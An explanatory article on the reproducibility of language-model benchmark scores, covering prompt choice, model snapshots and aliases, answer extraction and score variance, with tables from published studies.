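# Reproducing few-shot results from language models with undisclosed prompts and changing APIs

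## What a few-shot score depends on

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers measure its abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it answers correctly. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one question, including instructions, examples and the question itself. Since 2020 many researchers have relied on few-shot prompting, which means putting a handful of solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training.

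Many published few-shot scores come from proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which run on their developers' computers. Researchers use these models through an API, which accepts a prompt over the internet and returns the model's text. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, found that 84.98% of its sample studied OpenAI's closed GPT models, and 41 of the papers used GPT-3.5.

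In a reproduction, other researchers try to obtain a published result by the same procedure. With a hosted model, they may find that the paper omits the prompt, that the company has changed the model without changing its name, or that the company no longer offers the model.

### From examples to a percentage

Few-shot prompting took its standard form with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model on more than two dozen datasets without training it further on any of them.

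A researcher who wants such a score starts from a pool of solved examples, usually the benchmark's own training questions. The researcher picks a few, puts them in an order and fills a template, which fixes the instruction, the field labels and the line breaks. The test question goes at the end, with a blank where its answer belongs. For a benchmark of hotel reviews, a complete two-example prompt could look like this:

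```
Decide whether each hotel review is positive or negative.

Review: The shower was cold and nobody answered the phone.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Every room had a view of the sea.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I would not stay here again.
Sentiment:
```

A script sends this text to the API and the model continues it, ideally with the word "negative". The next step is answer extraction, in which a rule or code turns the model's text into an answer that the script can mark right or wrong. The model may return "Negative." with a capital and a full stop, or "negative" followed by an invented fourth review. A rule that accepts only the exact lower-case word marks both of these wrong, while a rule that searches for the word anywhere, ignoring case, marks both right. The script repeats the process for every test question and averages the marks. Researchers call software that does all of this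 an evaluation harness.

In the notation of *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021), the examples form a context string C = {x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ}, where each x is an input, each y is its answer, and k is the number of examples (2 in the hotel prompt). The model assigns a probability p(y | C, x) to a possible answer y for the new input x. This probability depends on the whole string, so replacing an example, swapping the two examples or deleting a blank line can change which answer is most probable.

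### What "5-shot" leaves open

Papers often describe a prompt with a phrase such as "5-shot", which gives the number of examples and nothing more. Suppose the pool holds 100 solved examples. A researcher has 100 options for the first place in the prompt, 99 for the second, and so on:

100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 = 9,034,502,400

With a fixed template, five examples drawn from a pool of 100 can form 9,034,502,400 different prompts. There are 75,287,520 possible sets of five, and each set can be ordered in 120 ways. The count alone does not establish how much the scores of these prompts differ, but *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* reports that GPT-3's results fluctuated significantly with the examples chosen.

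Researchers may choose the number of examples by testing which number scores best. Brown and colleagues usually used between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Where a dataset had separate development and test questions, they tried several numbers on the development questions and used the best one on the test questions. They also drew a new random set of examples for each test question, whereas other researchers use the same set for every question, and both procedures count as "few-shot". Brown and colleagues printed their exact phrasings in an appendix, so a reader can rebuild the templates, but would also need a record of the random draws to rebuild each prompt.

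A few-shot score depends on the prompt's format as well as the number of examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the same team recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items with an arrow before the answer. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several such examples and 72.5% with one. It scored 76.2% with no examples and a different format.

A few-shot score also depends on how answers are marked. On multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the options instead of extracting an answer from generated text. In most cases they compared probabilities per token so that longer options were not penalized. On three datasets they used a different correction because it had raised scores on the development questions. For most of 2023, researchers could not simply copy this method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5, because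 OpenAI's API did not return token probabilities for that model. OpenAI announced in November 2023 that the API would soon return them for the most likely tokens.

### Who controls the inputs

Put together, these pieces make the score a function of six inputs:

score = f(W, S, P, D, E, T)

W stands for the model's weights, S for the serving system (the hardware and software that run the model for customers), P for the prompt, D for the decoding settings, E for answer extraction and T for the test data. Written out, the score is the average, over every question q and correct answer a in T, of

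mark( E( M( P(q); W, S, D ) ), a )

where M is the text that the model returns and "mark" is 1 if the extracted answer matches a and 0 if it does not. The best-known decoding setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next token is. Above zero, one prompt can yield different texts on different tries, and a published score is then one draw from a range of possible scores. API models often vary even at temperature zero, as *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

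| Input | The researcher's part | The provider's part |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (W) | Picks a model name | Trains, changes, replaces and withdraws the model |
| Serving system (S) | None, short of paying for reserved capacity | Runs the hardware and software |
| Prompt (P) | Writes the instruction and template, picks and orders the examples | Converts the text to its own format and may add to it |
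| Decoding settings (D) | Sets temperature and other options | Decides which options exist and what their defaults are |
| Answer extraction (E) | Writes the rule | Decides whether the API returns probabilities as well as text |
| Test data (T) | Picks the benchmark and the questions | None, though its training data may contain the questions |

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the researcher controls W and S. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* points out that the provider of a hosted model can retrain it, modify its parameters or replace it without telling anyone. Even when the provider announces a change, customers cannot be sure of keeping access to the old version.

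The provider can change the prompt before the model receives it. When OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo for developers in March 2023, its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while the new ones took a sequence of messages, which OpenAI's software converted into its own format. A researcher moving the hotel prompt to the new model had to decide whether to send it as one message or to give each example its own messages. Either way, the model received something other than the text as typed. Providers may also insert a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text, and *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* warns that this can make a model unpredictable even for someone who has the published prompt.

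Reserving dedicated machines to avoid the shared serving system was impractical. OpenAI offered them in the same announcement, but estimated that they could make economic sense for customers running more than about 450 million tokens a day. A benchmark run of 1,000 questions with 1,000-token prompts uses about one million tokens.

*A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) identifies poor documentation as the main obstacle to reproducing evaluations. It lists what researchers fail to document: datasets, prompt construction, model details, decoding strategy, response parsing and evaluation method. The list covers nearly everything in the function above. It does not list the serving system separately, and an outside researcher could document little about that system.

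### The models that papers call GPT-3.5

Papers usually report a model's weights by name, but they have used the name "GPT-3.5" for at least eight models. Most of the confusion comes from two kinds of identifier, snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is a dated model version with its own identifier, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, where 0613 stands for June 13. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which the provider can point at a new snapshot. A script that calls the alias keeps running after the switch but uses a different model.

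| Identifier | Input | When the alias gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to it |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Plain text | Never |
| text-davinci-002 | Plain text | Never |
| text-davinci-003 | Plain text | Never |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Plain text | Never |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Messages | March to June 2023 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Messages | June 2023 to February 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Messages | Never |
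| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Messages | From February 2024 |

The first entry belongs to Codex, OpenAI's family of models for writing code. OpenAI offered text-davinci-002 before it publicly used the name GPT-3.5, so a paper may also call that model GPT-3. The instruct model came later, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists it as the replacement for both text-davinci models.

The dates in the table follow OpenAI's announcements, which changed over time. In March 2023 the company planned to move the alias in April. The first move came in June, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) scheduled the alias to switch to the -0613 snapshot on June 27. In November OpenAI released -1106 and said the alias would move to it on December 11, then cancelled the move and deleted the sentence announcing it from its post. OpenAI eventually moved the alias directly from -0613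 to -0125, as announced in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024).

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a user pasted the company's model table, which contains the abandoned plan. A reader who knew only that a paper had used gpt-3.5-turbo on December 20, 2023 would pick the wrong snapshot from that table.

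Mistaking one snapshot for the other could change a score even if both encoded the same facts. According to OpenAI, -1106 did 38% better than its predecessor on internal tests of following a requested format, and an answer-extraction rule written for the old model's output may score the new model's output differently. The -1106 snapshot also accepted about 16,000 tokens by default, compared with 4,096 for -0613, so more examples fit into a prompt.

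In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) studied 72 security papers that relied on language models and found that more than a fifth left unclear which model had produced the results. They ask authors to state the exact snapshot, for instance by endpoint version or access date. An access date helps only if the reader can also find out which snapshot the model's alias pointed to on that date.

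Researchers use "drift" to mean a change in a hosted model's behaviour under an unchanged name. Moving an alias to a different snapshot is one cause, but whether snapshots themselves drift is disputed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that each pinned model was "stable, meaning that we won't make changes that impact the outputs". The user who started the forum thread alleged that the company kept altering both -0301 and -0613 after their release. Another participant replied that the snapshots "really are static", that any change would be a bug, and asked for evidence. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, regard the promise as still untested in practice.

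OpenAI has continued to use both undated and dated names for later models. Its list of retirements pairs gpt-5 with gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI will shut both down on December 11, 2026.

### What counts as getting the result again

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society and publisher, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under its definitions, a result is reproduced when a different team obtains the same measurement "with stated precision" using the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. For computational work, this means using the original author's artifacts, such as code and data. A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with a different measuring system, using artifacts it developed entirely on its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words to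 match usage in other sciences, so "replicated" on a badge from before May 15, 2020 means what "reproduced" means now.

Studies of hosted models fit neither definition well. The model is part of the measuring system, and the original authors can share their prompts and code but not the weights or the serving system. If the provider has pointed the alias to a different model version, the second team has a different setup without having chosen one. Yet the attempt is not a replication either, because the second team runs the first team's code instead of developing its own independently. Angermeir and colleagues had this problem when repeating published studies and decided to use the two terms interchangeably.

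*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) separates the outcome of an experiment, the analysis of that outcome and the interpretation of the analysis. For a few-shot benchmark, this means a second team can try to match the outputs, the score or the conclusion.

Matching outputs is the strictest target because the model has to return the same text for every question. The seed setting that OpenAI introduced in November 2023 makes matching outputs more likely, but the company promised consistent completions only "most of the time".

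A reproduction can match a score only within a stated error, which should measure how much the score varies between runs on the same questions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model always answers 300 correctly, always fails 100 and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 70%. If the answers vary independently, the variance of the score between runs is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all questions, divided by 500², where pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i. The standard deviation is one percentage point, so two runs should differ by less than about 2.8 points 95% of the time. The textbook formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives a standard error of about two points because it includes variation from the choice of questions, which doesn't apply when a second team uses the same 500. If the first team scored 70% and the second scores 66%, the gap would be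 within chance under the textbook formula, although something has probably changed.

Teams rarely know each pᵢ, but they can estimate the spread by running the experiment several times. Angermeir and colleagues did this and counted a reproduction as likely when the original value fell inside a 95% interval computed from their own runs.

The conclusion drawn from few-shot scores is usually a comparison. *Epistemic Parity* (2022), a study of reproducibility in research on data privacy, treats a finding as a claim supported by a true-or-false comparison between values, and a conclusion as a broader inference from one or more findings. Suppose a paper reports that prompting method A beats method B by 70% to 65%. If a later snapshot of the model gives 60% and 54%, neither score has been reproduced, but the conclusion still holds. If the original scores were 70% and 69%, a second run could give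 69% and 70%, which would reverse the conclusion even though each score was well within its margin of error.

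## Published scores without published prompts

Without a record of Brown and colleagues' random draws, anyone who repeats one of their GPT-3 tests has to fill in part of the prompt. Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022) did so for three sets of factual questions in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*. They wanted GPT-3 as a baseline for their new prompting method, but they could not reproduce its published scores through OpenAI's API and left it out of their comparison.

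### GPT-3's question answering, run again

The questions came from Natural Questions (Google searches), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and WebQuestions (questions drawn from Google's search suggestions). The model had to answer from memory. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer after a script had lowercased both and removed articles, punctuation and extra spaces.

Su and colleagues queried two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, with 0, 1 or 64 solved examples. They tried two prompt formats: the one described in the GPT-3 paper, which puts "Q: " before each question and "A: " before each answer, and one from the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. For comparison, they also ran two models they had trained themselves, with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

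| Size | Examples | Questions | GPT-3 paper | API, GPT-3 format | API, EleutherAI format | Team's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M (Ada) | 0 | Natural Questions | 1.75 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 350M (Ada) | 0 | TriviaQA | 7.61 | 5.45 | 5.54 | 5.04 |
| 350M (Ada) | 0 | WebQuestions | 3.20 | 1.92 | 2.46 | 2.12 |
| 350M (Ada) | 1 | Natural Questions | 3.07 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 350M (Ada) | 1 | TriviaQA | 12.90 | 10.26 | 10.02 | 9.75 |
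| 350M (Ada) | 1 | WebQuestions | 6.20 | 5.07 | 5.61 | 5.12 |
| 350M (Ada) | 64 | Natural Questions | 4.46 | 3.43 | 3.71 | 3.85 |
| 350M (Ada) | 64 | TriviaQA | 16.30 | 12.46 | 12.46 | 11.66 |
| 350M (Ada) | 64 | WebQuestions | 12.60 | 10.73 | 10.29 | 10.97 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 0 | Natural Questions | 4.40 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 3.88 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 0 | TriviaQA | 19.70 | 9.84 | 12.77 | 14.13 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 0 | WebQuestions | 4.63 | 2.12 | 5.22 | 5.61 |
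| 1.3B (Babbage) | 1 | Natural Questions | 5.43 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 4.71 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 1 | TriviaQA | 26.50 | 20.56 | 21.45 | 21.21 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 1 | WebQuestions | 9.15 | 8.27 | 9.45 | 8.76 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 64 | Natural Questions | 9.72 | 8.28 | 7.81 | 7.87 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 64 | TriviaQA | 32.10 | 24.70 | 24.93 | 24.88 |
| 1.3B (Babbage) | 64 | WebQuestions | 19.60 | 18.95 | 18.16 | 17.52 |

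Of the 36 API scores, 34 are below the published figure. The two exceptions are both Babbage scores on WebQuestions in the EleutherAI format. Different random draws of examples would raise some scores and lower others, and they cannot explain a gap on prompts that contain no examples. The largest gap in the table is on a prompt without examples, where Babbage scored 9.84% on TriviaQA, about half the published 19.70%.

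The format does not explain much of the shortfall either. Without examples, switching to the EleutherAI format raised Babbage's WebQuestions score from 2.12% to 5.22%. With 64 examples, the two formats never differ by more than 0.8 points, probably because so many solved questions show the model what an answer should look like. The TriviaQA scores with 64 examples are still four to seven points below the paper's. The remaining possible causes are differences in the model, the test questions or the scoring. TriviaQA exists in more than one version, and Su and colleagues used the unfiltered one.

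The main weakness of the comparison is that the team may not have tested the same model that produced the published scores. OpenAI had not published the sizes of Ada and Babbage, so the team relied on an EleutherAI blog post that inferred them from the models' performance. This is somewhat circular, because the team used similar scores on some tests to identify the models, then counted different scores on other tests as a failure to reproduce. If Babbage was smaller than 1.3 billion parameters, or came from a different training run, its low scores would be no evidence against the published ones.

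With 64 examples, the team's own models, whose sizes were known, scored within 1.5 points of the API models on every dataset. This suggests that the inferred sizes of the API models were about right, but it does not establish that OpenAI was serving the weights that Brown and colleagues had tested.

Su and colleagues never ran the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but they conjectured from the two small models that its scores would not reproduce either. This conjecture affected their headline result. Their method scored 68.6% on TriviaQA with a 530-billion-parameter model, the best result in their table for a system that answered from memory. Brown and colleagues had reported a higher score, 71.2%, for the largest GPT-3.

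### Llama 2 on school arithmetic

With open-weight models, there is little doubt about which model answered. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested three such models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems with numerical answers, to see whether encouraging phrases such as "This will be fun!" improve a model's arithmetic. They also compared their scores with those reported by the models' publishers. Meta had reported 29% correct for Llama 2 13B. Battle and Gollapudi got 7% when the model had to answer immediately and 43% when the prompt told it to reason step by step first.

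The score of 0.07 comes from 100 questions. The score of 0.43 is an average over two sets of 100, together about 15% of the test set, with a prompt that optimization software wrote. Because the researchers used only some of the questions, the textbook formula for sampling error applies. It gives a standard error of √(0.43 × 0.57 / 200) ≈ 0.035 for the higher score and √(0.07 × 0.93 / 100) ≈ 0.026 for the lower. Meta's figure is four standard errors below the higher score and more than eight above the lower, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences unless the questions at the start and end of the test file are unusual.

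Drift cannot explain the gap, because the downloaded weights do not change. Meta had not published its prompt, and Battle and Gollapudi write that they "can only speculate" about the cause. Their own results narrow the possibilities, because room to reason affected the score far more than the tone of the system prompt did. On the same 100 questions, with the same four solved examples and no system prompt, adding an opening line of reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.47. Across 60 different system prompts, scores stayed between 0.07 and 0.08 without reasoning and between 0.41 and 0.49 with it.

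The reasoning prompt was unusual because its printed template asks for reasoning but its four examples contain only final answers. Including worked solutions or more examples might have produced yet another score.

Different weights may also explain the difference from Meta's score. Battle and Gollapudi ran the version of Llama 2 trained for chat, while Meta's figure probably describes the base version. The software used to run the model could also be a cause. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the weights, prompts and hardware held fixed.

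The gaps were smaller for the other two models. Mistral AI had reported 0.52 for Mistral-7B, higher than the researchers' 0.41. Meta had reported 0.57 for Llama 2 70B, lower than the researchers' 0.61, so a publisher's undisclosed prompt does not always produce the higher score.

### Two ways to put a multiple-choice question

For multiple-choice benchmarks, even a complete list of questions and options leaves a basic decision open. In the cloze style, the prompt contains the question alone:

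```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
Answer:
```

The harness then compares the probabilities of the options' text ("oxygen", "carbon dioxide" and so on), as Brown and colleagues did. In the other style, which takes its name from the benchmark MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
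A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer:
```

A model that can identify the correct answer by its text can still fail when the prompt requires a letter, if it has not learned to answer that way. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the answer style affects scores when the prompt contains no solved examples. They used the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. For MMLU, they compared the letter style with a hybrid of the letter and text styles.

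| Model | ARC, cloze | ARC, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Asking for answers by letter instead of in the cloze style raised Mixtral-8x7B's ARC score by 24.6 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14.3. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze style and 26.5% with letters, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its outputs showed that it had not followed the letter format. EleutherAI had trained GPT-NeoX on its own dataset, and Biderman and colleagues remark that if letters had been the standard style at the time, they might have concluded that the dataset was worthless.

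The order of the five models hardly changes in these results, with only Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX swapping places on ARC, when both are near chance. The gaps between models change a great deal. Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 9.9 points in the cloze style and by 46.5 with letters. A 2023 comparison by Fourrier and colleagues, which Biderman and colleagues recount, gives stronger evidence that rankings can change. Three programs presented as running MMLU gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently.

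Even the averaging method can shift an MMLU score by several points. The official script averages over all questions, while some researchers average the 57 subject scores.

Technical reports often omit the prompt style, so Biderman and colleagues had to work it out from published scores. Their ARC results were consistent with those Mistral AI had published for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2 70B when they used prompts with answer letters, but not when they used cloze prompts. They infer that Mistral AI and Meta both used letters on ARC, although they found no documentation of it. Comparing one of those scores with a cloze score from another paper would mean comparing prompt styles as well as models.

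### Examples, order and layout

The hotel-review prompt from the previous section shows how examples can bias an answer. If four of five example reviews are positive, the word "positive" has appeared four times after "Sentiment:", and the model becomes more likely to write it again. Order also matters, because a model may be more likely to repeat whichever label came last. Using equal numbers of each label removes the first bias but not the second. The content of the examples matters too, since two reviews about cold showers help more with a third review about plumbing than with one about noise.

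Most well-known measurements of these effects are dated, since they describe models from 2020 to 2023. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of GPT-3's instability to a bias towards labels that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near the end of it, or were common words in general. They measured this bias by replacing the test input with "N/A", which should favour no label, and corrected the model's probabilities accordingly. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

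*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier findings that reordering the examples in a prompt could by itself change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In experiments it cites by Lu and colleagues (2022), results ranged from near chance to near the best then known, depending on the order. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found differences of up to 76 points on Llama 2 13B when they changed layout details such as spacing, capitals and separators.

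The order of examples has less effect on newer models. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each, and scored every prompt on the same 500 test questions. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open-weight models, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

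A standard deviation of two points is still a problem for a paper that reports a small improvement. If two teams use the same model, examples and questions but each put the examples in a random order, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.0 ≈ 2.8 points. Assuming a normal distribution, about one pair of teams in twenty would get scores that differ by more than 5.5 points.

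The gap can be wider if the first team searched for a good order. Li and colleagues found that testing 128 orders on a separate set of questions was enough to find one nearly as accurate as the best. A second team that knows only the number of examples would, on average, get an order of average quality. Reusing a good order from another benchmark would not help either, because the best order for GSM8K did no better than a random one on MATH, a set of harder problems, and vice versa.

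On tasks without reasoning, the order of examples matters less as their number grows. But when the examples contain worked reasoning, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that accuracy varied more across five random orders as examples were added. Researchers who use long prompts of worked solutions therefore have more reason than others to publish the exact order.

### Prompt effects in models from 2025 and 2026

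In *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest recent effects of changing a prompt. Their benchmark tests models as agents that answer questions about land and climate by calling mapping tools. Switching to the next version of the system prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 25.8% to 48.4% (24 to 45 of 93 tasks) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30.1% to 41.9%. Both gains are larger than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the benchmark's ranking.

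Each of these scores comes from a single run, but repeated runs of the nine ranked models had standard deviations of at most 4.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 22.6 points. The prompts contained no solved examples, so this is evidence about instructions rather than few-shot prompting. Agents may be especially sensitive to changes in instructions. In 68% of the ranked models' failures, the agent had not called a tool the task required, and a system prompt can address that directly.

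Outside agent tasks the effects are mostly smaller. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They introduced typos, padded prompts with quotation marks or line breaks, added context and paraphrased. For each kind of change they recorded the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant, in percentage points:

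| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

These figures overstate what a careful second team would encounter, because they record worst cases and researchers rarely add typos by accident. Padding is a more realistic reproduction problem, since a stray line break is easy to add when copying a template. It lowered the scores of the two commercial models by less than two points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by more than twenty. Paraphrasing had little effect on any model except GPT-5. Comparisons between models were more fragile. A single kind of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

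The team also separated the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a question correctly under some variant of the prompt and 0 when it does not. Then

Var(Y) = Var(average of Y for each question) + average(variance of Y within each question)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when answers to the same question switch between right and wrong as the prompt changes. The second term made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in the model's output counts as an effect of the prompt.

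In some tests, changing the prompt has almost no effect on scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three conditions on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test: no system prompt, an expert persona and a fixed answer format. GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores each changed by no more than two points in any comparison. But models that get 97% to 99% right have little room to improve, and the smaller models' scores varied too much to rule out an effect.

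Even a small prompt effect can change a ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, more specific prompts raised one measure of text similarity by 0.028 on average, while the 15 models' scores spanned 0.121. Some models moved by up to ten places because many in the middle of the table had nearly the same score. The strongest and weakest groups remained separate under all the prompts.

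A good prompt for one model does not necessarily suit another. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 similar prompts for grading journal articles. Prompts that worked well with Google's Gemma 3 27B tended to work badly with a small ChatGPT model. The effect of a prompt can also change between versions of one model, as it did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Publishing a prompt lets others repeat a measurement, but the prompt may not be fair to other models they add.

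### Answers that the scoring rule cannot read

Researchers can change a score substantially by changing only how they extract final answers from the model's output. Verma generated one set of answers to GSM8K with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.37%. Requiring a number after four hash signs, the benchmark's own marker for a final answer, gave 87.87%. A rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

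The limit on output length can lower the score even more, because a rule cannot extract an answer the model never reached. The score was 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of the outputs, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

Strict scoring rules penalize models for the style of their answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that scored 0.3% when its whole output had to equal the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. In *AuditKIT* (2026), the Llama 2 13B chat model that Battle and Gollapudi had used scored 58% at labelling film reviews, while two other models scored 90% and 93%. When a text pattern was used to extract the labels from the same outputs, the differences between the three models were no longer statistically significant.

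More lenient rules cause other errors. One scorer written for *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) accepted any single capital letter as an answer without checking that it was among the options, so it could count the word "I" as a choice. This introduced errors of 32 to 41 points, which the study's main scorer avoided by checking the letter against the options.

Lenient scoring rules can also be unfair. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) asked models to put their final answer in a marked box, and used a looser search when a model did not. Models that ignored the instruction were therefore scored more leniently. One that used the box on 6% of exam questions ranked two places above one that used it on 95%. The benchmark now ranks models by their boxed answers and reports the lenient score alongside.

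Prompt wording can affect whether an answer is extracted correctly. A new wording may lead a model to write "the answer is (2)" where it used to write "B", and a rule that expects a letter then marks the answer wrong even though the model chose the same option. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, scoring the answers first by conventional rules and then with a second language model as judge.

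The two scoring methods differed most on ARC. Across the 12 templates, the accuracy of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, had a standard deviation of 28 points under conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 under conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, it was 0.96 under both methods. The conventional scorer for MATH checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, so a carefully written rule can do as well as a judge.

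The ARC experiment changed what was marked as well as how strictly. Its conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options, as in the two styles that Biderman and colleagues tested, while the judge read the models' written answers. The result is good evidence against measuring chat models by option probabilities, but weaker evidence that applying a rule to written answers would have exaggerated the effect as much.

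Better scoring did not remove all the sensitivity to prompt wording. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Average scores can stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A second team with a different prompt might therefore match a published score but get different results on many individual questions.

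The main judge in these tests was Gemini 2.0 Flash, another hosted model. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini made almost no difference on ARC, which suggests that the choice of judge matters little when the correct answer is short and known. Repeating a score that depends on a judge still requires the judge's prompt and exact version, as well as those of the model under test.

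## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Once a prompt is public, anyone can send it unchanged to two versions of a model and measure how much the score depends on the version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, using the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent each question as a user message, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness.

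| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Runs as returned and passes tests | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
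| Visual puzzles written as grids of numbers | 467 | Exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Questions for an agent that searches Wikipedia | 7,405 | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

For some of these scores, the paper's text and charts differ by up to about two points, and the table uses the values from the charts. A happy number is one that reaches 1 when its digits are repeatedly squared and added. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1 + 0 = 1. In each question, the model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval.

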